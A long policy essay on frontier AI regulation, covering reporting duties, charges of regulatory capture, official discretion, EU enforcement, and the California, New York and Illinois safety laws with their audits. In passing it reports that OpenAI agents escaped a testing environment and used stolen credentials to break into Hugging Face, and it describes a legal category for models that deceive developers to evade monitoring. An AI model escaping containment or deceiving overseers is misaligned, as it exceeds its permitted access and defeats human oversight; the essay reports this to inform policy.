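In *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay, Parekh (2026) says that the powers to test and to pace together come close to "a license to train". They would amount to licensing only if a company had to pass the tests before going ahead, and the legislation would have to settle that.

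Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In September, he said his reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

Amodei's change of mind gives some support to the information-gap argument. He could see Anthropic's unreleased models, and he came to want stronger rules than the company had asked for in June. But the public learned of his concern because he decided to write about it, and another executive with the same knowledge might have kept quiet. A reporting duty is meant to get that information to officials whether or not an executive speaks up.

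Other developers supported parts of the plan. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay hours later, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies could exceed these limits only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Parekh notes that they specified no government role or means of enforcement. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

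A bill may now get further than it would have a year ago. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised that AI will be a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

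David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his explanation: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. The large company could still gain overall if the startup closed.

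The objection is much stronger against the November plan than against a plain reporting duty. Embedded evaluators, outside tests and waiting periods are expensive. In 2024, the Commerce Department expected a reportingduty to require a few hundred hours of paperwork for at most 15 companies, which would not have kept anyone out of the market.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which developers the rules should cover. 24/7 Wall St. reported that when Sacks attacked an earlier bill in October, he allowed that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A revenue threshold or a high capability threshold could largely meet that condition. In response to Sacks, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. This is a fair reason not to exempt every small model, but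 his point about cost remains, because the developers of small models could least afford to comply.

Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation, and said the company had kept advocating it anyway. That shows persistence but does not address fixed costs. He could more persuasively point out that a power to block dangerous training would affect Anthropic before almost anyone else. But a leading company may benefit from a rule that slows everybody down. The details of the law, such as who is exempt and who pays for the tests, will show more about its effect on competition than anyone's motives can.

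*Frontier AI Regulation* conceded in 2023 that regulation can strengthen established companies even when the regulators are competent, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. It also used "regulatory capture" differently from Sacks, to mean that an agency comes to serve the industry because it knows less than the companies it oversees. Reporting alone could cause this, since officials who learn about AI mainly from company reports may come to see the risks as the companies do. The remedies the paper listed include independent expertise, job rotation for officials, and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated.

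According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue the company that made it. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that liability is sufficient. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks for regulation "in addition to" liability and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

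Liability and reporting work better together than Sacks's contrast suggests. Amodei would hold a company responsible when it fails to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence about that is in the company's files. A dated report of what the company knew would help a court decide, if the court could obtain it. But liability usually applies only after someone has been harmed, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

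### What the argument takes for granted

The case for reporting depends on truthful reports, and penalties for false statements help only if someone can detect the falsehoods. An outsider may never discover that a company left out its worst test result. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers, and Kolt and colleagues suggest auditors approved by regulators. Amodei concedes of his own industry that without embedded evaluators, "it is difficult for the public to trust" what AI companies say about safety.

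Officials must also be able to understand what they receive. A generalist might be reassured by a report even though a biologist may see that the test left out the hardest step in making a weapon. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending biological findings to biosecurity agencies and hacking results to cybersecurity agencies, so that one office doesn't have to master everything. Specialists would then handle each subject, but more people would hold sensitive information, and there might be nobody who sees all the findings about a model.

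Finally, someone has to act on the reports. Cohen expects that disclosing errors and AI systems' independent actions will change how companies behave and increase demand for regulation. The public can exert that pressure only if it sees the disclosures, but the answers to the 2024 American survey were confidential. When reports stay secret, the response depends on officials who have the legal power to act and the will to use it.

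## The case that reporting gives officials too much discretion

Critics of reporting fear that officials will use the reports, and the power to demand them, in ways that no law describes. A House subcommittee heard this case against the American order on March 21, 2024. The transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), records three critics from free-market research groups: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution defended the order.

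Some of the criticism was inaccurate. Huddleston said developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming, but Section 4.2(a) required them only to report the results of relevant tests. The critics made a stronger case when they described what officials could do with powers that seem modest as written.

### Choosing who has to report

Chilson told the subcommittee that the order named general categories of information and gave officials broad authority to decide what to request within them. Officials also had some choice about whom to ask, because the duty extended to companies that only intended to build a powerful model, and intent is much harder to establish than compute. Chilson had heard that the government was already requesting information from some companies in December 2023, although he understood that no existing model had reached the threshold.

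An official who wanted to burden a particular company could therefore lower the threshold until it covered that company, or decide that the company intended to cross it. Under the proposed rule, the official could then ask about almost anything related to safety or national security, and each step might look lawful. Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, added that the order had no natural end date, because it used a law meant for emergencies to govern a technology that was here to stay.

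The best reply is that few companies were affected and that a published threshold applies equally to rivals. According to the notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, revisions to the threshold might also limit how many more companies had to report as the technology spread. Critics sometimes made the duty sound broader than it was. In his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) noted that the order's definition of AI probably covered financial software from the 1980s. That definition mattered for other parts of the order, but the reporting duty did not cover such software.

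The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, blamed Congress for the president's reliance on an old law. He said Congress had passed only 31 laws so far that term, half of them to name post offices. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reporting rule and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. Explicit authorization would settle whether the president had the authority, but the new law could be just as open-ended. To reduce officials' discretion, Congress would have to list the permitted topics and require officials to give reasons for moving the threshold.

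The criticism applies more strongly to the 2026 order, which did not itself define a "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. Companies may decline to take part under that order, but the 2023 order at least gave them a numerical threshold they could check to see whether the rules covered them.

Chilson also warned that companies might deliberately stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations to avoid reporting. That seems unlikely if crossing it only means paperwork. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models did stay below it, but the company attributed this to better algorithms, and the federal reporting duty had ended more than a year earlier.

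### Pressure without orders

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday. On Friday, an official who has read the developer's report calls to say that the biology results make his agency uncomfortable. He has no power to stop the release and does not claim to have any. But the developer is waiting for an export license from the same department and hopes to sell to the military. A month's delay would cost it some revenue, while an unfriendly department could cost it much more, so it waits. The developer has nothing to challenge in court because it formally made the decision itself.

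Huddleston made a milder version of this argument. She said the order, even where vague, signaled to innovators that the government expected them to seek permission first. Thierer warned of "jawboning", in which officials use informal pressure to get what they could not lawfully require.

The agency in this example could have been the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have received the American reports and also administers US export controls. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by the trade group Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), mentions the bureau's export control role approvingly. In June 2026, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, so developers now know the controls can be used this way.

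A questionnaire can also pressure companies to adopt practices that the government has not required. SIIA asked the Bureau to focus less on whether companies would "pause" development or deployment, and more on whether they had the right safeguards. It also wanted the Bureau to recognize that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. These requests suggest that the confidential 2024 survey had asked about both subjects. The order did not require companies to have a plan for pausing or to let outsiders judge a release, but a company might find it easier to do these things than to tell the government every quarter that it did not.

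Supporters could reasonably say that this is how accountability should work, since having to explain a practice gives a company a reason to improve it. But outsiders had not seen the questions, so they could not debate whether it was sensible to expect a plan to pause, or notice if officials pressed one company harder than another.

Governments issue export licenses and award contracts whether or not developers file reports, and an official can make the same phone call after reading the news. Reporting gives the official early notice, so the call can come before the release, but this adds little when developers already give the government early access voluntarily. Abolishing reports would leave the official's other powers in place. It would do more good to send reports to an office that does not issue licenses or buy software, and to make officials put any request for a delay in writing.

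### Voluntary standards and Meta's refusal

Chilson describes how a voluntary document can acquire legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, often cites established best practices when it argues that a company with a data breach acted unfairly. He expected agencies to use the AI guidance that the 2023 order commissioned the same way. He also thought courts might adopt NIST's testing standards when deciding whether a company had been careless, in which case a company could lose for ignoring a document that no legislature had passed.

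Meta made a related complaint when it refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went beyond the AI Act, according to Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He added that this "over-reach" would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

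Kaplan was right that the Code adds to the Act's text, most obviously with the safety report due at release, but nobody had to sign it. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that OpenAI regarded the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules.

Later events have given Meta's complaint more support. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, concludes that the Office expects a developer to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, a company that refuses to sign the Code still has to match most of its contents.

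Officials need some standard for judging whether a developer has assessed its risks properly, because the Act leaves much unspecified. A published code at least lets companies see that standard in advance and argue against it, which they could not do with the American questionnaire. The arrangement becomes unfair if officials treat every departure from the Code as suspicious, even when a company's own method is equally good.

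### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements and promotes Europe's AI industry. EU law requires national data protection authorities to act with complete independence, but the AI Office has no comparable guarantee. In principle, a commissioner could delay a case against an American developer to help a trade negotiation, or speed it up to help a European rival.

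The EU's relations with Washington add to the concern about discretion. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the US government opposes international AI regulation because it expects such rules to hold back innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement anyway. Her portfolio includes the AI Office, so she also oversees the enforcement of AI rules within the EU.

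American critics also argue that the Act burdens their country in particular. Writing for a Washington research group, Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that it imposes disproportionate costs on American companies and could weaken them against China. She also describes those companies as the leading suppliers of AI to the EU, so even a neutral law would cost them the most. The Decoder reported that the Commission refused a two-year delay to the Act requested by companies including Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, which is some evidence against favoritism toward European companies.

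The Commission has some protection against political interference. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, and the EU's courts can cancel the Commission's fines. The Commission has enforced competition law under a similar arrangement for decades. The American reporting system offered less protection, because the Bureau is part of a department whose head the president can fire at will.

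A lack of staff can give officials more discretion, even though it might seem to reduce the danger of overreach. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that small has to choose which developers to examine closely, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it chose them because of risk or politics.

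The procedure for investigations raises a separate concern about fairness. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that an October draft would let companies see the Commission's case file only through outside advisers. This would protect any rivals' trade secrets in the file, but the company's own engineers, who may be best able to spot a mistake in the evidence, would have to rely on what the advisers could tell them.

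### Using reports for other purposes

Thierer told the subcommittee that governments had previously used such information to curb behavior they disliked, or to intimidate people without due process. Mace asked whether developers should have to give the government test results concerning politics or religion. The 2023 order's interim list of test areas included neither subject. But the proposed rule in the Federal Register defined red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", which could cover tests of how a model talks about religion. In Europe, the Code of Practice calls for developers to name the topics they want their models to refuse.

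Officials with this information could press a company to change what its model says. The Utah Attorney General, who led a letter from 20 states to the Commerce Department, warned that regulation could introduce political bias by suppressing whatever the administration considered "disinformation". Chilson feared that people would also censor themselves when using AI. That is less convincing because the reports described models, not users' conversations. Turner Lee thought the critics were confusing government surveillance with accountability for high-stakes technology.

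Procurement is a less dramatic but more likely use of the reports. The Bureau's notice said the reports would help the government decide which models were secure enough for defense products. The Bureau conducts its industry surveys at the request of offices in the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, among others, and these agencies also buy technology. A buyer who had read a developer's report would know about the model's unpublished weaknesses and the company's plans for the next six months. This might help the government avoid a bad purchase, but it would also give the buyer a strong advantage in negotiating the price.

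The 2026 arrangement brings the two roles closer together. The Congressional Research Service expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming. Three days after signing the June order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. The National Security Agency therefore helps select models for early review and belongs to the community that wants to use them. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026 has also made it easier to imagine officials using a confidential report against a company they dislike.

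Confidentiality rules address only part of this objection. The Defense Production Act limits disclosure of survey answers, which protects a developer from leaks to competitors but much less from officials who use the answers inside the government. The Bureau's notice proposed no limit on such use. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act is better in this respect because it requires each formal request to state its purpose. An American law could similarly bar contracting officers from seeing safety reports.

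### A target for spies

Three weeks after the 2023 order, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *How the White House’s AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) that reports about security can create a security risk. He compared a developer to a jewelry store, which is safe partly because thieves have to guess how the owner protects it. A government database describing how each developer guards its weights would help a foreign intelligence service plan a theft. An enemy could use a list of large computing clusters to choose which sites to attack in a cyberwar.

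The government's record of protecting sensitive information is not reassuring. In the mid-2010s, hackers reportedly working for a foreign state stole information on tens of millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management, which kept the government's background checks. Mace pointed out that the Commerce Department had failed to keep hackers out of Secretary Raimondo's email account. When asked whether the department could keep developers' secrets from China, Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes.

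The order did not ask for the model weights, so a spy who had read every report would still have needed to break into a company to get them. The list of clusters was probably less sensitive than Villasenor feared, because a very large data center is hard to hide. It needs land, building permits and enough electricity for a small city. The descriptions of security measures were more dangerous, because they would have put the weak points of every leading developer in one place.

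Villasenor wanted companies to report only very general information, on the assumption that someone would eventually steal it. This would reduce the harm from a breach but make the reports less useful. If a company says only that it "restricts access to model weights", a spy learns almost nothing, but neither does an official who wants to know whether one dishonest engineer could copy them. Inspectors could instead read the details at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions. That would take more time and require officials expert enough to judge the details on the spot.

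### New and open developers

The 20 attorneys general also argued that the order would "further entrench large tech incumbents", as quoted by Fox News. Eric Burlison, a Republican member of the subcommittee who had worked in healthcare software for 20 years, drew a comparison with federal requirements for electronic medical records, which he said had driven many suppliers out of business and left what was basically a duopoly.

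Industry groups thought the Bureau had underestimated the work involved in its AI reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said each report would need input from the teams responsible for computing infrastructure, model development, testing, business forecasts and legal advice. If each company needed ten times the Bureau's estimate of 333 hours a year, at $200 an hour, its annual cost would be about $670,000. The table compares this with the cost of one training run, assuming, as before, that 10^26 operations cost about $140 million.

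| Reporting threshold | Cost of a training run at the threshold | Annual reporting cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | $140 million | 0.5% |
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | 5% |
| 10^24 operations | $1.4 million | 48% |

Even if this pessimistic estimate is right, reporting requirements would not keep a serious competitor out of the market at the original threshold, though they might at 10^24 operations. The danger to new companies therefore depends mostly on whether officials can lower the threshold without exempting small firms.

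Large companies may also gain an advantage if they help write the questions. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA, another technology trade group, asked the Bureau to develop its questionnaire in close consultation with industry, especially the companies likely to exceed the thresholds. This is practical because those companies know which questions they can answer. But they would also be shaping requirements for future competitors, which lends some support to the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks later made against Amodei's plan. CCIA also requested an open consultation, which would at least let smaller developers object.

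Reporting raises different problems for developers that let anyone download their model weights. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that a compute threshold could burden open-source projects while missing some highly capable models. Volunteers cannot afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so at that level the burden would fall on companies that publish their weights, such as Meta in 2024. Some of the order's questions, such as who possessed the weights and how the company protected them, would have made little sense for a published model, because anyone could have a copy and the company no longer protected the weights.

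For open-weight developers, the report filed before release matters more. Officials cannot recall published weights, so they have a strong reason to object before release. Informal pressure would therefore affect these developers more than companies that can withdraw a model later.

### What better rules could fix

The trade groups that commented in 2024 mostly wanted to change the reporting rule, not abolish it. SIIA and CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted them annually. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and a short confirmation in place of a full report when nothing had changed. SIIA asked for a more secure channel than email and for questions limited to what national defense required. It warned that too much information could overwhelm the Bureau. The Bureau could have accepted most of these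 requests and still learned what it needed.

All three groups wanted an exemption from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. This would have made the problem of discretion worse. Companies have good reasons to keep their answers secret, but an exemption that also covered the questions would hide how officials used their power. The Bureau could publish its standard questionnaire and the number of additional questions it sends without revealing anything about a particular model.

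Thierer, Huddleston and Chilson argued that any reporting duty, whatever the questionnaire asks, gives officials early knowledge of a technology, and that those officials may have other ways to pressure its makers. Chilson preferred laws against specific harms, whether or not they involve AI. That approach would give officials much less influence over developers, but they might not learn about a dangerous model until someone had used it to do harm.

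## The case for public reports and outside auditors

Some people distrust officials as much as the critics do, but want more disclosure instead of less. When a developer reports in confidence to the executive branch, the public cannot judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. It also cannot judge the officials, because it doesn't know what they learned or whether they acted on it. Voters still don't know, for example, whether any company reported a dangerous result in the confidential American survey of 2024. The White House has not even published its 2026 framework for testing models.

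In Bovens's terms, the developer answers to a single forum, and the officials who make up that forum answer to nobody. People who hold this view want developers to publish their safety rules, independent auditors to check companies' claims, and the law to protect employees who reveal that a company is breaking its own rules. They also want legislators to write these duties into statute. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. Trump could revoke the 2023 order by himself, but a governor who dislikes a state law has to persuade the legislature to repeal it.

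California, New York and Illinois have passed the laws closest to this approach. All three laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis described the new approach as "very light-touch". The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

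A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers only harm caused by expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or by the model's escape from control.

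The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. A company can therefore drop a promise to stop training at a certain level of risk, but it has to explain the decision publicly.

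SB 53's second requirement is that developers publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. For a smaller company, the report contains little more than contact details, the release date and the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. Many developers already publish a technical document called a system card with each model, and that can serve as the report. Developers do not have to give officials the report before they publish it. Unlike the 2023 order, SB 53 also does not require them to report planned training runs.

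The law requires a transparency report only when a third party gets access to a model, so a company does not need one for a model it keeps for its own use. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But California defines an incident narrowly, counting the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must report stolen weights within five days whether or not anyone is hurt. The one California category that does not require harm covers a model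 that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An incident from July 2026 shows how much this definition may leave out. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. That account mentions no deaths or injuries. If there were none, whether SB 53 required a report would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much their conduct raised the risk of a catastrophe.

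### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and repeats most of California's duties, along with the compute threshold and the revenue test. The final version omits the clause on distilled models that legislators passed in June 2025. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

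The act also creates an office, funded by large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share of the office's costs and filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts. This requirement resembles licensing but is closer to a compulsory register, since the act does not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

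A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of a year's sales. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, 500 times as much.

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, but Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It generally takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and certain other duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois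 Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

California protects employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The protections do not cover reports to journalists, so an employee who took the same evidence to a newspaper would have to rely on other laws.

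Members of the public can read what a company publishes, but they cannot sue under the New York or Illinois acts and depend on the state's attorney general to enforce them. The attorney general is elected in all three states, so voters have some influence over enforcement, which they did not have with the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### What stays confidential

The public can read the frameworks and the transparency reports. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, and Illinois amended its records law to exempt certain information. New York's office will publish anonymized, combined information about incidents every year from 2028. It can also share individual reports with other government bodies, and those copies stay exempt from disclosure.

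Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In California and New York, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The three laws therefore only partly meet the demand for public reports. Outsiders still have to trust the company and a state agency about a model that the company uses internally. The transparency duty also doesn't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

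### What an audit can establish

A published framework is useful only if the company follows it. Lawyers at Akerman point out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that it does. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the provision.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the auditor evaluates whether the company has substantially complied with the act, examines its internal controls, and identifies any material violations. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and to give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

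Such an audit mainly tests whether a company follows its own rules. If a company's framework commits it to having outside biologists test every model, and to withholding any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen, an auditor can check whether the biologists did the test and what they found. But a company with weak rules may also get a clean report, because almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing".

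In the Illinois Senate, Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being the auditor. Legislators responded by specifying auditors' qualifications, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, and Curran later co-sponsored the bill. TechNet, an industry group, remained concerned about what the state would ask private auditors to decide. That concern is reasonable, because financial auditors work from accounting standards that took decades to develop, and nobody has a comparable standard for judging whether a company has managed the risk of an AI catastrophe.

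California is trying to build up the auditing profession first. SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, 2026). The criteria must cover technical expertise and conflicts of interest. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. SB 813 does not require developers to hire one. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Illinois will require audits from January 1, 2028, so its first audits may begin before California has designated any organizations.

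### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have voluntarily let outsiders work inside their companies. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

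OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom governments place in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, while a developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them. Evaluators who value their access therefore have a reason to soften their criticism. So far, METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic publicly, as it did in November over the company's risk report.

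Redactions have mattered more than the word "narrow" suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, though METR, unlike Anthropic, does not sell the models.

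### Checking the government's tests

Outsiders could also check officials' work. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

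It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The order also gives "trusted partners" early access to the most advanced models, without public criteria for who qualifies. The second proposal would have NIST publish such criteria, in consultation with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

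The research centers would be independent of developers but not of the government, because they are paid by the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. They could probably find a technical flaw in a benchmark more easily than they could challenge a decision their sponsor wanted. Published criteria for trusted partners would help outsiders more, because a hospital network or power company that officials turned down could see which requirement it had not met.

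### The costs of publication

Publication can help attackers. A full account of how testers got a model to assist with a pathogen would show readers which steps are hardest, and a precise description of a filter would help someone get around it. For this kind of reason, Kolt and colleagues wanted sensitive reports to go to officials and independent experts instead of the public.

Redactions reduce the danger, but the company decides what to redact, and an embarrassing test result can easily look like a sensitive one. Illinois handles this better for audits, because the state gets both the full audit report and the redacted version and can compare them. California's attorney general could seek the full text, which companies must keep, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions hid a violation.

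Companies may also write vaguely when they know the public will read the result. The law encourages this to some extent, because if a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will advise it to promise as little as possible. New York's law requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks, but a court would have to decide how much detail is enough. Outsiders can at least expose vague promises once companies publish them. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve companies' commitments because the companies had published their frameworks.

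An auditor depends on what the company lets it see. The Illinois law sets rules on auditors' access, which voluntary evaluators have to negotiate. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired may hesitate to write a harsh report. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. Supporters of audits want regulators to have such a roadmap, but if companies respond by discussing their worst problems only with their lawyers, auditors will find less. Illinois could reduce both problems by choosing the auditors itself and charging the companies for the work.

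### Conflicting laws and federal preemption

State laws mostly overlap so far, although developers complain that they will conflict. The three laws use the same compute threshold and revenue test, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. New York's office can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incidents in place of its own, as long as the state gets a copy of each report. The laws overlap partly because they require little that companies were not already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that states had enacted modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. The burden would grow if more states added their own requirements, as Illinois did with audits.

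Congress could preempt all of these laws, meaning that a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it proposed federal duties on transparency, incidents, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

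Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Senate negotiators have worked on a different bargain that would override state AI laws but also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

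On September 24, the Illinois attorney general announced that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had asked Congress to regulate AI immediately but preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry. The group also wanted the government to lead the response to serious incidents and publish its findings, which the state laws do not require for individual incidents.

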